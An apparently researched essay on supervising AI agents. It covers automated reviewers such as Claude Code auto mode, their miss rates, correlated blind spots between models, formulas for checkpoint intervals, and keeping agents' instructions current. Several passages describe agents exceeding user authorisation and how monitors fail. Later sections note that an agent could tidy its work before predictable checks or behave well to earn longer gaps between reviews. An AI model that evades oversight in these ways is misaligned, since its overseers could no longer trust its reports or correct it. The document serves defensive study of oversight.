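The formula implies a rule for individual prompts. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, r the reviewer's present reliability, and m the number of dangerous actions they have yet to review before reaching the floor. Once the reviewer is past capacity, one more prompt catches a danger with probability p × r, but it costs two points of reliability on each of the m later ones. It is worth asking only if

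p × r > 0.02 × m

If r is 0.6 and m is ten, the action should be more than one-third likely to be dangerous.

As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse with load, so it isn't evidence about how real people tire. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of planted dangers even when fresh. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes a different model of fatigue, and its ranking of approval policies changes with the settings. The 64% figure is therefore no guide for a real company. The model is useful because it includes the load that each prompt adds, so approving a harmless request can make a reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one later.

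### How automated reviewers work and where they fail

Automated reviewers are an attractive remedy because they don't get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later. Most other actions go to a language model that makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user.

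In Anthropic's own tests, this procedure mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions.

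Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when an agent is fast. Under the same rules and error rate, the hotel's agent would have 20 actions blocked by mistake in about 5,000, and the system would call the manager at about 10:10 p.m.

Automated reviewers, like people, can lack information. The same short command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent purpose secretly destroyed or overwrote something. Without a reviewer, 72% of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this only to 63%, though it used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer.

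Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's reviewer with one that first runs each command in an isolated environment and reads a short report of what changed. With the same models, harm fell to 7%, and the new reviewer wrongly interfered with only 2% of matching tasks whose tools were harmless. The method works only when a trial run can be undone, so the hotel couldn't use it to check an email to a supplier.

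When an automated reviewer is unsure, it usually refers the decision to a person, so that person's judgement limits how much protection the reviewer gives. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 60% of those seven. For another group, an AI reviewer settled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked only 54% of the seven, despite having fewer decisions to make. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since most people in both groups were happy for the agent to phone the airport.

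### Whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

The simplest way to automate review is to have the agent's own model do it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions, changing only whether each action appeared as the model's own earlier output or as new input from the user. Models tended to be more lenient when the action appeared to be their own. In one test, a model rating code in a fresh conversation scored a randomly chosen working solution higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated code within the same response that produced it.

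Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, so a developer can reduce it by starting the review in a new conversation. This makes the model less lenient but does not fill gaps in its knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code checks the code against itself, because it has no independent statement of what the code should do. If the reviewer misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent, it will approve the mistake.

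Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models marking other models' answers tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

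*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. These results make it unsafe to assume that two reviewers fail independently. However, the studies cover exam questions, CVs and forecasts, and mostly older models, so they don't show how often a reviewer that checks an agent's commands would err.

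A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share m of the dangerous actions, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

of them. Let m be 11%, auto mode's miss rate in the tester study. With unrelated misses (ρ = 0), only 1.2% of the dangers get past both. With ρ at 0.5, 6.1% do, and with ρ at 1 the second reviewer is useless.

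People might make a better second check because they miss different things than the machine does. In Anthropic's study, the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's works out to only about 0.09. But this hardly mattered because the testers missed so much. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A more attentive person who caught half of all dangers, independently of the machine, would cut the share that gets through from 11% to 5.5%. That is slightly better than the second AI reviewer with ρ at 0.5, even though the person alone misses far more.

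This advantage could shrink if AI systems learn from people's approvals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI agent trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make errors that later human review is unlikely to catch.

### What people still have to audit

A company could add another AI system to review the reviewer, but that system would need checking too. At some point people have to do the checking, and they can't read every decision.

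People can decide what the reviewer should block. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules for blocking actions, which users can edit, and by default it trusts only the project the user is working on. The right settings depend on how much risk the principal accepts. When Turan had a language model rate the 125 actions in different roles, it considered 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. A more capable reviewer can't resolve that difference, because it depends on what the principal wants. So does consent, which auto mode misread more often than anything else. For example, only the hotel's manager knows whether "restock the kitchen" was meant to cover a new freezer.

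People also need to check the actions the reviewer approved. They notice a mistaken block when the agent reports it or the work stalls, but a mistaken approval may leave no sign until it causes harm. Reading a random sample is an inefficient way to find these mistakes. If one in 1,000 approved actions is dangerous, a person who reads 300 of them has a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

Planting known dangers is a better way to test the reviewer, as it is with human overseers. If the reviewer catches all of n planted dangers, its true miss rate on dangers of that kind is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Catching all 300 out of 300 suggests a miss rate under 1%. But the tests have to resemble real use. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's review of its own actions can look reliable on a fixed set of examples and then do much worse on actions the model has just taken.

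It also helps if someone other than the reviewer's maker tests it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past auto mode and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tested it on the withheld attacks. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These new misses are a reason to repeat the whole test after every update.

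A person should still judge the few remaining actions, whose harm would be large and lasting, before the agent takes them. Overseers who rarely do this may lose the skill, so they need practice as well as time. But approval as thorough as Schulman's is feasible for a small number of actions. If the hotel's agent referred three contracts a week to the manager, and each took 11 minutes to review, the manager would spend 33 minutes a week on them.

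## How often a person should check

Each week the hotel manager can approve three contracts in advance, but most of the agent's actions go ahead without approval and still have to be reviewed by someone. A checkpoint is a planned point at which a person inspects the agent's work so far and confirms or corrects it. Checking too often wastes the person's time and delays the agent, but if checkpoints are too far apart, one early mistake can spoil a lot of later work. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the best interval.

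### A formula for the interval

Suppose an agent is correcting a company's supplier records on a private copy, at one step every six seconds. A person reviews the work after every n steps, and the agent waits during the review. The calculation needs three more quantities:

- C is the cost of one review.
- q is the chance that a given step introduces an error.
- r is the cost of each step the agent takes between an error and the next review.

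Spread over n steps, a review costs C/n per step. The chance of an error between two reviews is about q × n. The error is equally likely to enter anywhere, so on average n/2 steps follow it, and each of them costs r. That adds q × n × (n/2) × r per interval, or qnr/2 per step:

cost per step = C/n + qnr/2

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is least where its derivative, −C/n² + qr/2, equals zero, which gives

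n = √(2C/(qr))

If a review takes 300 seconds, one step in 10,000 introduces an error, and the agent has to redo every step after an error at six seconds each, the person should check every √(600/0.0006) = 1,000 steps, or every 100 minutes. Reviewing and redoing then each take an average of 0.3 seconds per step.

In these figures, a second of the person's time is worth the same as a second of the agent's. If the person's time is worth four times as much, C rises to 1,200 and the best interval doubles to 2,000 steps.

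The formula comes from computing, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state. Young derived it in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) for long jobs that might crash. His computer needed 15 seconds to save its work and failed about every 14.7 hours, so the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves. It has been in use for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

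Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once, whereas an agent's error can stay hidden until the next review. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyzes errors that only a verification reveals. The computer then has to repeat the whole segment since the last good save. The same applies to a reviewer who can see that something is wrong but not where it started. The average loss is n steps instead of n/2, and the best interval in the example falls to 707 steps, or 71 minutes.

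Saving more often can make recovery harder. In one example from Aupy and colleagues, a computer kept only its last three saves during a ten-day run, and errors took time to detect. When a save took ten minutes, the risk of having no clean copy left was about 1 in 2,600. When a save took one minute, the best interval between saves fell from about 100 minutes to under 35, so three saves covered much less time and the risk rose to about one half. Verifying the work just before each save removes this risk.

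### How exact the numbers need to be

The formula is an approximation that holds only while q × n is small, meaning most intervals contain no error. In the example, q × n is 0.1, and an exact calculation changes the best interval only to about 1,035 steps. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, simulated a computer that takes five minutes to save. A rule like Young's worked well with an average of one failure a day, started to break down at one failure every six hours, and failed entirely at one every 15 minutes.

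Nobody knows q exactly, but a moderate error in estimating it raises the cost only slightly. The best interval depends on the square root of q, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval twice or half its best length, which raises the cost by 25%.

How often a reviewer checks can depend more on the error rate they expect than on the actual rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers that could look up each of nine items in a draft. A lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either all nine items or none, switching from none to all at error rates between 2% and 5%. When the true rate was 30% but the reviewers were told it was 3%, they made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. A company that tells its reviewers an agent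 is nearly perfect may therefore get reviews that check little or nothing.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best share to review is about a fifth.

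### What a faster agent changes

Now suppose the agent works ten times faster, at 0.6 seconds a step, while reviews still take five minutes. If an error only means redoing work, the redoing is ten times faster too, so r falls to 0.6. The best interval between reviews grows to 3,162 steps, but the agent completes them in about 32 minutes.

The result is worse if the agent writes to suppliers directly and each wrong message does a fixed amount of damage, equal to six seconds of delay. Then r doesn't fall as the agent gets faster, so the best interval stays at 1,000 steps, which now take ten minutes. At a hundred times the original speed, they take one minute, so the agent needs a five-minute review after every minute of work.

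If the agent waits during reviews, 1,000 steps and a review now take six minutes instead of 105. An agent that is a hundred times faster therefore gets the work done only 17.5 times as fast, and even a faster agent couldn't raise this above 21. If the agent doesn't wait, five people have to review at the same time to keep up, and the agent gets further ahead of each reviewer.

Agents that make fewer errors could be reviewed at the longer interval again. But for the agent that is 100 times faster to go 100 minutes between reviews, its error rate would have to fall from one error in 10,000 steps to one in 100 million.

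Many real tasks probably involve outside damage of this kind. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35.

### Placing checks within a task

The formula treats every step alike. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, let the chance of success and the cost of checking differ from step to step. They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. The participants usually followed the same cycle:

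1. They confirmed whether the result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
4. The agent redid the work from that step onwards.

Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(j) be the shortest expected time needed to finish the task once step j is confirmed. The expected time from step i is then

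T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The last term is V(m−1) because the person now knows that the steps before m are right, while the redone steps still need checking.

The best schedule has the smallest T, but T depends on how well the rest of the task goes. Zhou and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step so that each step's calculation can use the best way to finish the rest of the task.

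Their example has five steps, with success chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time drops out because someone has to correct every error whatever the schedule. If only step 5 remains, the expected time U is one unit for the check, plus a 15% chance of needing one unit to diagnose, one to redo and then U again:

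U = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + U), so U = 1.53

With steps 4 and 5 remaining, the person could check once at the end. There is a 15% chance that step 4 is wrong, which takes one unit to find and two to redo, and a 12.75% chance that step 5 is the first wrong one, which takes two to find and one to redo:

T = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so T = 2.39

Checking after step 4 as well would take 3.06 units, so it is better to let the agent run to the end. Zhou and colleagues report more closely spaced checks in the earlier, less reliable part of the task. Once step 1 is confirmed, their program checks after step 2, after step 3, and then not until step 5.

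### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

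Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Early checks look especially worthwhile for tasks like those in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, where faults tended to occur early.

The average saving probably overstates what people would gain in ordinary use, because every trial used to measure it contained a planted error. At the success rates built into the schedules, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. More reliable agents also need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step image task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, if each succeeds 99% of the time. For the 99% case, the simple formula gives an interval of 14 steps, which is fairly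 close.

The model also assumes that the output is clearly right or wrong, that errors carry over into later steps, and that a person who approves the current step can treat all earlier ones as correct. Errors therefore have to be visible to someone who looks. But even in the initial study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

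Under the simple formula, missed errors shorten the best interval between checks. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed about 40% of silent defects. If each review has a 40% chance of catching an error, reviewers miss it 1.5 times on average before catching it, and the agent takes an average of 2n steps after the error before it is caught, instead of n/2. In the original example, the best interval halves to 500 steps, and the total time lost per step doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

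Even this is optimistic because it assumes each check has an independent 40% chance of catching the error. Someone who misses an error because they don't know what to look for will probably keep missing it. In that case, improving the review would help more than checking more often.

### How many agents one person can check

Research on robots offers a simple estimate of how many agents one person can supervise. Two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The number of robots a person can handle, called fan-out, is

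fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot gets attention, the others can work unattended. Using the best review interval as the neglect time and five minutes as the interaction time gives these results for the supplier example:

| Agent | Time between reviews | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 minutes | 21 |
| Ten times faster, errors only need redoing | 32 minutes | 7 |
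| Ten times faster, each wrong step does fixed damage | 10 minutes | 3 |
| A hundred times faster, each wrong step does fixed damage | 1 minute | 1 |

These are upper limits. A person with 21 agents would have no free time, and if two agents needed attention at once, one would have to wait. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which robot to help and then understand its situation. They think understanding the robot's situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If it doubled the review time to ten minutes, the limit at the original speed would fall from 21 agents to 11.

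Interaction time is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long robots stay active and how many one person can run, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. For example, if agents can work unattended for an hour and one person manages seven of them, each interaction takes about ten minutes.

### Fixed, random and event-triggered checks

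A person can check at fixed intervals, at random times or when something triggers an alarm. Checking at fixed intervals limits how long an error can last if the reviewer catches it. With a check every 1,000 steps, an error lasts an average of 500 steps, and at most 1,000, before the next check. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* allows the frequency of checks to vary over time, which makes sense if failures are more likely at some stages than at others.

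Checks at fixed intervals do little to prevent rare, severe harm. If one step in a million does immediate damage H, it adds an average of H/1,000,000 in damage per step, however often a person checks. Reducing that average requires limiting what the agent can do or having a person approve risky steps beforehand.

An agent may also learn when checks happen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that knows it is being evaluated may adapt to the evaluation. This matters most when the reviewer looks only at the current state of the work, because the agent could tidy up just before a check, and less when the reviewer reads a complete record that the agent can't alter.

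Random checks are harder to predict, but they leave errors undetected for longer. If every step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a check, an error goes undetected for 1,000 steps on average, twice as long as with a fixed check every 1,000 steps. About 5% of gaps between checks are longer than 3,000 steps. In the example, the best average interval becomes 707 steps, and the total cost is 41% higher than with the best fixed schedule.

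A compromise is to check one random step in each block of 1,000. The average wait for the next check is then 583 steps, and the gap between checks never exceeds 2,000. However, an agent checked early in a block could work out that it won't be checked again until the next block.

Random timing matters less when the agent isn't trying to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues simulated random checks at many rates, with 5,000 runs for each. Their calculated schedule was only slightly faster than random checking at the best rate, which used about the same number of checks. For tasks with similar steps, choosing the right number of checks seems to provide most of the benefit.

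Event-triggered checks direct attention to where something seems wrong. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the alternatives with a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can get past while the guard is looking at another picture. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, the guard sees waving trees on a windy night.

An alarm also misses errors that look normal. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a monitor that steps in when a coding agent's actions match set patterns, such as repeating itself. Of the 152 tasks that still failed, 35 never triggered it. In those cases, the agent had changed the wrong code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, but its actions followed no unusual pattern.

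Slow drift can also fail to trigger an alarm. If the hotel's system alerts the manager when daily spending rises by more than 10% from the day before, spending could rise by 1% every day and double in 70 days without an alert. A manager who reviews spending regularly can also miss the drift if they compare each week only with the last. Comparing spending with the original budget would reveal it.

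### Adjusting the interval to recent errors

Errors may also come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) fitted models in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of another. These models predicted later incidents better than matching models that ignored history, both on records from coding agents and on a separate set of 950 test runs. The analysis was exploratory and some error labels were provisional, but it gives a reason to check more often after an error. If an incident makes errors four times as likely for a while, the simple formula halves the time between checks.

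*Cadence* tests a schedule that does something similar. An AI monitor first checks a coding agent after five steps. When it finds no serious problem, it adds two steps to the interval, up to a maximum of 20. When it does find one, it makes the agent redo the current step and returns to checking every five steps. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared this with fixed intervals on 300 software repair tasks, using the same monitor and the same kinds of correction:

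| Schedule | Checks per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 12.5 | 45.7% |
| Every 5 steps | 8.0 | 42.0% |
| Every 7 steps | 5.1 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive | 5.9 | 42.3% |

The adaptive schedule did as well as checking every five steps, but used about a quarter fewer checks. The agent solved slightly more tasks when it was checked every three steps, but the difference could be due to chance. Without a monitor, it solved only 17% of the tasks, so much of the improvement came from having another model's advice. The results support adjusting the interval, but they don't show how much a human reviewer would contribute.

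An adaptive schedule still depends on noticing errors. If the monitor misses one, the wait before the next check gets longer when it should get shorter. An agent could also get longer gaps between checks by behaving well for a while. A maximum interval limits both problems, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

The hotel could combine these methods. Besides setting limits and taking calls about unusual orders, the manager would compare total spending with the budget every week and examine 20 random orders that had raised no alarm every morning. If one order in 20 had the same fault, one morning's sample would miss it 36% of the time, but a week of samples would miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

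## Keeping people and agents working from the same picture

All 20 orders that the hotel manager examines in the morning could follow the agent's instructions and still be wrong for the hotel. Suppose a conference of 120 guests cancels at seven in the evening, an hour after the manager has gone home. The agent keeps buying food for the conference all night, within its budget and from approved suppliers. An inspection checks whether past work was right, and these orders were right according to the agent's instructions. Synchronisation means bringing the principal and agent back to the same picture of the facts, the plan, the goal and the agent's authority, so that the next work starts from the current versions of all four.

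Each of these can go out of date separately. The cancelled conference changes the facts. The plan changes if the chef replaces a set menu with a buffet, and the goal changes if the owners decide that throwing food away is worse than sometimes running out. The agent's authority changes if the finance director takes over approving new suppliers. The agent also learns things that the manager doesn't know, such as a fish supplier's new prices, so each has to keep the other informed.

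A checkpoint is a convenient time for people and agents to share what they know, but inspecting the work doesn't ensure that they do. The manager could approve all 20 orders and never mention the conference. Telling the agent about it would take a two-minute call and wouldn't require checking any orders.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the manager hears about the cancellation at nine and contacts the agent, which has started separate sub-agents for food, linen and cleaning supplies. A full exchange has five steps:

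1. The agent marks its state. It records which version of the instructions it is using, which orders it has sent and which are still drafts, and it sends no more food orders until the exchange is over.
2. The agent reports changes and assumptions. It has been buying for 300 guests, as in Monday's forecast, and has switched fish suppliers because the usual one raised its prices.
3. The manager updates the goal or the limits. The forecast drops to 180 guests, the food budget drops with it, and the new fish supplier is acceptable for this week only.
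4. The update reaches every sub-agent. The software gives the new instructions a version number, sends them out and waits for each sub-agent to confirm them.
5. The agent restates the update in terms of what it will do. It will cancel tonight's salmon order, leave the cleaning supplies alone and return to the usual fish supplier on Monday. The manager confirms this or corrects it.

The restatement guards against an agent receiving an instruction but misunderstanding it. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) draws on research into human conversation, which distinguishes acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. In its example, a user at Columbia University in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a daytime flight from LaGuardia airport for under $400 would do, and the user replies that JFK is fine if it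 saves at least $100. Because the agent states its guess at what "affordable" and "convenient" mean, the user can correct it before any money is spent.

Long and Chilton argue for a position but report no experiment. An agent could also restate an update correctly and later act on an old assumption, so the manager should check the first few orders after the exchange.

With many sub-agents, the fourth step may be the hardest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a worker agent that has lost its authority over a task but keeps working because it never got the message. The remedy is a counter, called the epoch, that goes up each time the task changes hands. The system the agents are trying to change rejects any request with an old number, so the remedy works even if the message never arrives. The hotel's ordering system could likewise refuse an order placed under version 6 of the instructions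 once version 7 is in force. An order under version 7 would still have to pass the usual checks. An email straight to a supplier would bypass the version check, unless the hotel routes the agents' emails through a system that also checks the version.

### How many actions follow outdated instructions

Between the cancellation at seven and the call at nine, the agent took 2,400 actions, some of them for guests who weren't coming. How much work goes wrong this way depends on how often the principal's wishes change and how often the principal and agent check in. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, solved a similar problem for search engines, whose copies of web pages go out of date when the originals change.

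Suppose that changes come at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that nothing has changed t hours after a meeting is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T hours between two meetings gives the share of time in which the agent's instructions are current:

current share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the principal's wishes change once in ten hours on average, λ is 0.1. With hourly meetings the instructions are current 95.2% of the time, and with a meeting every eight hours 68.8% of the time. An agent working at a steady pace takes the remaining share of its actions on outdated wishes. Its speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it does determine how many actions that share amounts to over an eight-hour shift:

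| Time between meetings | Share on outdated wishes | Actions at 20 a minute | Actions at 200 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.8% | about 460 | about 4,600 |
| Eight hours | 31.2% | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |

To keep the faster agent down to 460 outdated actions a shift, the parties would have to meet about every six minutes.

Meetings held at random times leave a larger share outdated than regular meetings with the same average gap, T. Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for the current share is then 1/(1 + λT), so the outdated share rises to 9.1% for an average gap of one hour and 44.4% for eight hours.

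They also found that refreshing the fastest-changing items most often isn't always best. With hourly updates, a count of hotel bookings that changes ten times an hour is current only 10% of the time, and updating it twice an hour raises this to 20%. For a price limit that changes once an hour, the same increase in updates raises the figure from 63% to 79%. It makes more sense to connect the agent directly to the booking system and keep the meetings for things only the manager can tell it.

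The formula treats every action as outdated once anything has changed, although a cancelled conference doesn't affect an order for floor polish. It also assumes that changes are independent. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this assumption against four months of data from 270 websites, but a manager's wishes may well change in bursts, for instance after a weekly staff meeting. In that case, the best time to synchronise is straight after the meeting.

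A more basic objection is that the manager can send a message as soon as something changes, without waiting for a meeting. The formula leaves this out because search engines get no notice when websites change. Messages help a great deal when the manager knows that a change affects the agent's work. But a manager who doesn't realise that the agent is already buying for the conference has no reason to send one, and would learn of the problem from the agent's report of its assumptions.

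### A battle fought before the news arrived

American and British negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, British troops attacked an American force near New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men, dead, wounded, captured or missing.

The war was not formally over when this battle was fought, although people often describe it that way. The National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* shows that fighting was to stop only once both governments had ratified the treaty, which the United States did in February 1815. The commanders at New Orleans therefore had valid orders, and faster news of the signing would not by itself have obliged them to stop. The purpose of fighting had changed, however, because both governments' negotiators had already agreed to hand back nearly all the territory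 that either side took.

When a principal has decided to drop a project but hasn't yet signed the cancellation, the agent's old instructions still apply, and following them may be pointless or harmful. In the meantime, the principal can tell the agent that a change is pending and that it should put off anything irreversible.

The negotiators had allowed for slow news. Under the treaty's second article, each side had to return ships it captured more than 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast, 30 days after in the Gulf of Mexico, and 120 days after in the remotest seas. A company could similarly set the time from which new instructions bind each sub-agent, and decide beforehand who fixes whatever happens before then. This works when the result can be undone, as with captured ships and linen orders, but no clause could have made up for the deaths at New Orleans.

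### Waiting for an answer or carrying on

While the manager considers a question, the agent can pause or continue. Suppose that an answer takes 12 minutes and that the manager rejects the agent's proposal 10% of the time. Pausing always loses 12 minutes. Continuing loses time only if the manager rejects the proposal, in which case the agent wastes up to 12 minutes of work, plus the time U needed to undo it. The expected loss from continuing is therefore at most 0.1 × (12 + U) minutes, which is less than 12 as long as undoing the work takes less than 108 minutes.

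So the agent should usually carry on with drafts and private copies. It should wait before taking actions that nobody can undo, because U has no limit for them. Much work falls in between. In those cases, the agent can continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, draft the rest, and send nothing outside the company until the answer comes.

A rejection is harder to carry out when it arrives after the agent has built on the proposal. Suppose the agent asks whether it may change linen suppliers and carries on as if the answer were yes. By the time the manager refuses, it has ended the old contract, ordered 4,000 sheets and changed the delivery schedule for every hotel in the group. Refusing now means undoing several decisions, and the agent can find them all only if it recorded which ones depended on the pending answer. A manager who sees how much work would be wasted may also be more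 inclined to approve the change.

A person's answer can come too late to have any effect, as when an agent in the Relic organisation settled a matter before the person replied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the action.

A manager can also approve a plan that the agent has already changed. If the manager reads a plan at 9:00 and the agent revises it at 9:03, an approval sent at 9:05 applies to the old version. Each approval should therefore record the version it applies to, and the software should request approval again if the plan has changed since.

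Crashes create a similar confusion. An agent may send an order and then crash before recording that it did so, and its replacement, seeing an unfinished task, sends the order again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each operation an ID before carrying it out and reusing that ID for any retry. The supplier's system can then recognise the repeated order and return the earlier result. If it can't, somebody has to find out what happened before the agent tries again.

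### Anthropic's account of its own teams

Some companies already organise their work around these problems. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's staff work with agents in shared chat channels. One engineering leader took over a team with a large backlog and had a few people and agents sort through it. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed human input. Then they taught the agents to bring such decisions to a person. Every week, the agents compiled a report that included "lessons & missteps" so they would not repeat their mistakes.

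As the agents became more independent, the leader taught them to save up their questions so that a person could answer them in one pass. The agents also had to repeat the key context and limit how many things each person saw at once. Some staff have an agent that only decides which messages people need to see and how to group them. Others cap agents' daily work so that people can keep up with reviewing it and maintain their own skills.

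Anthropic's staff also write decisions down where agents can find them, because an agent has no access to what people agreed in a hallway or a private message. According to Anthropic, agents that can read the decisions from team meetings don't propose projects that the team has already set aside.

If agents finish 60 items a day and people can review 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten working days, 200 items are waiting, and a new one has to wait five days for review. By then, the agents may have built a lot of other work on it. Capping the agents at 40 items a day keeps the wait from growing but cuts their output by a third.

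Batching questions also delays the answers. If a question comes up at nine in the morning and nobody answers it until five, the agent spends eight hours idle or guessing, so urgent questions need a quicker route.

In the article, Anthropic describes its own practices and promotes Claude Tag, its product that lets agents join a team's channels. Anthropic reports that engineers have had agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but gives no error rate for those fixes and no comparison with teams that work differently. The article is good evidence that these practices are workable at a company with a lot of experience with agents, but it provides little evidence of how much they improve oversight.

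### How much communication agreement takes

Even a careful exchange may leave the parties with different views. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal estimates if they are honest, reason perfectly by the rules of probability, have a common prior, and have common knowledge of each other's present estimates. A common prior means that their probabilities for every possibility matched before either learned anything. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on.

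The theorem holds even if neither party knows what evidence the other has. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a useful quantum computer by 2050 at 5% and another puts it at 90%. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson points out that the second expert should expect the first to move, on average, to 90% after hearing the second's estimate. People rarely behave like that, and Aaronson wondered whether this was because reaching agreement takes too long.

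He found that it doesn't have to. Two such reasoners can take turns announcing their current estimates until, with probability at least 1 − δ, they differ by at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, and each message needs only two bits. For estimates within 0.1 of each other and a 10% chance of failure, that is 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how much each party knows.

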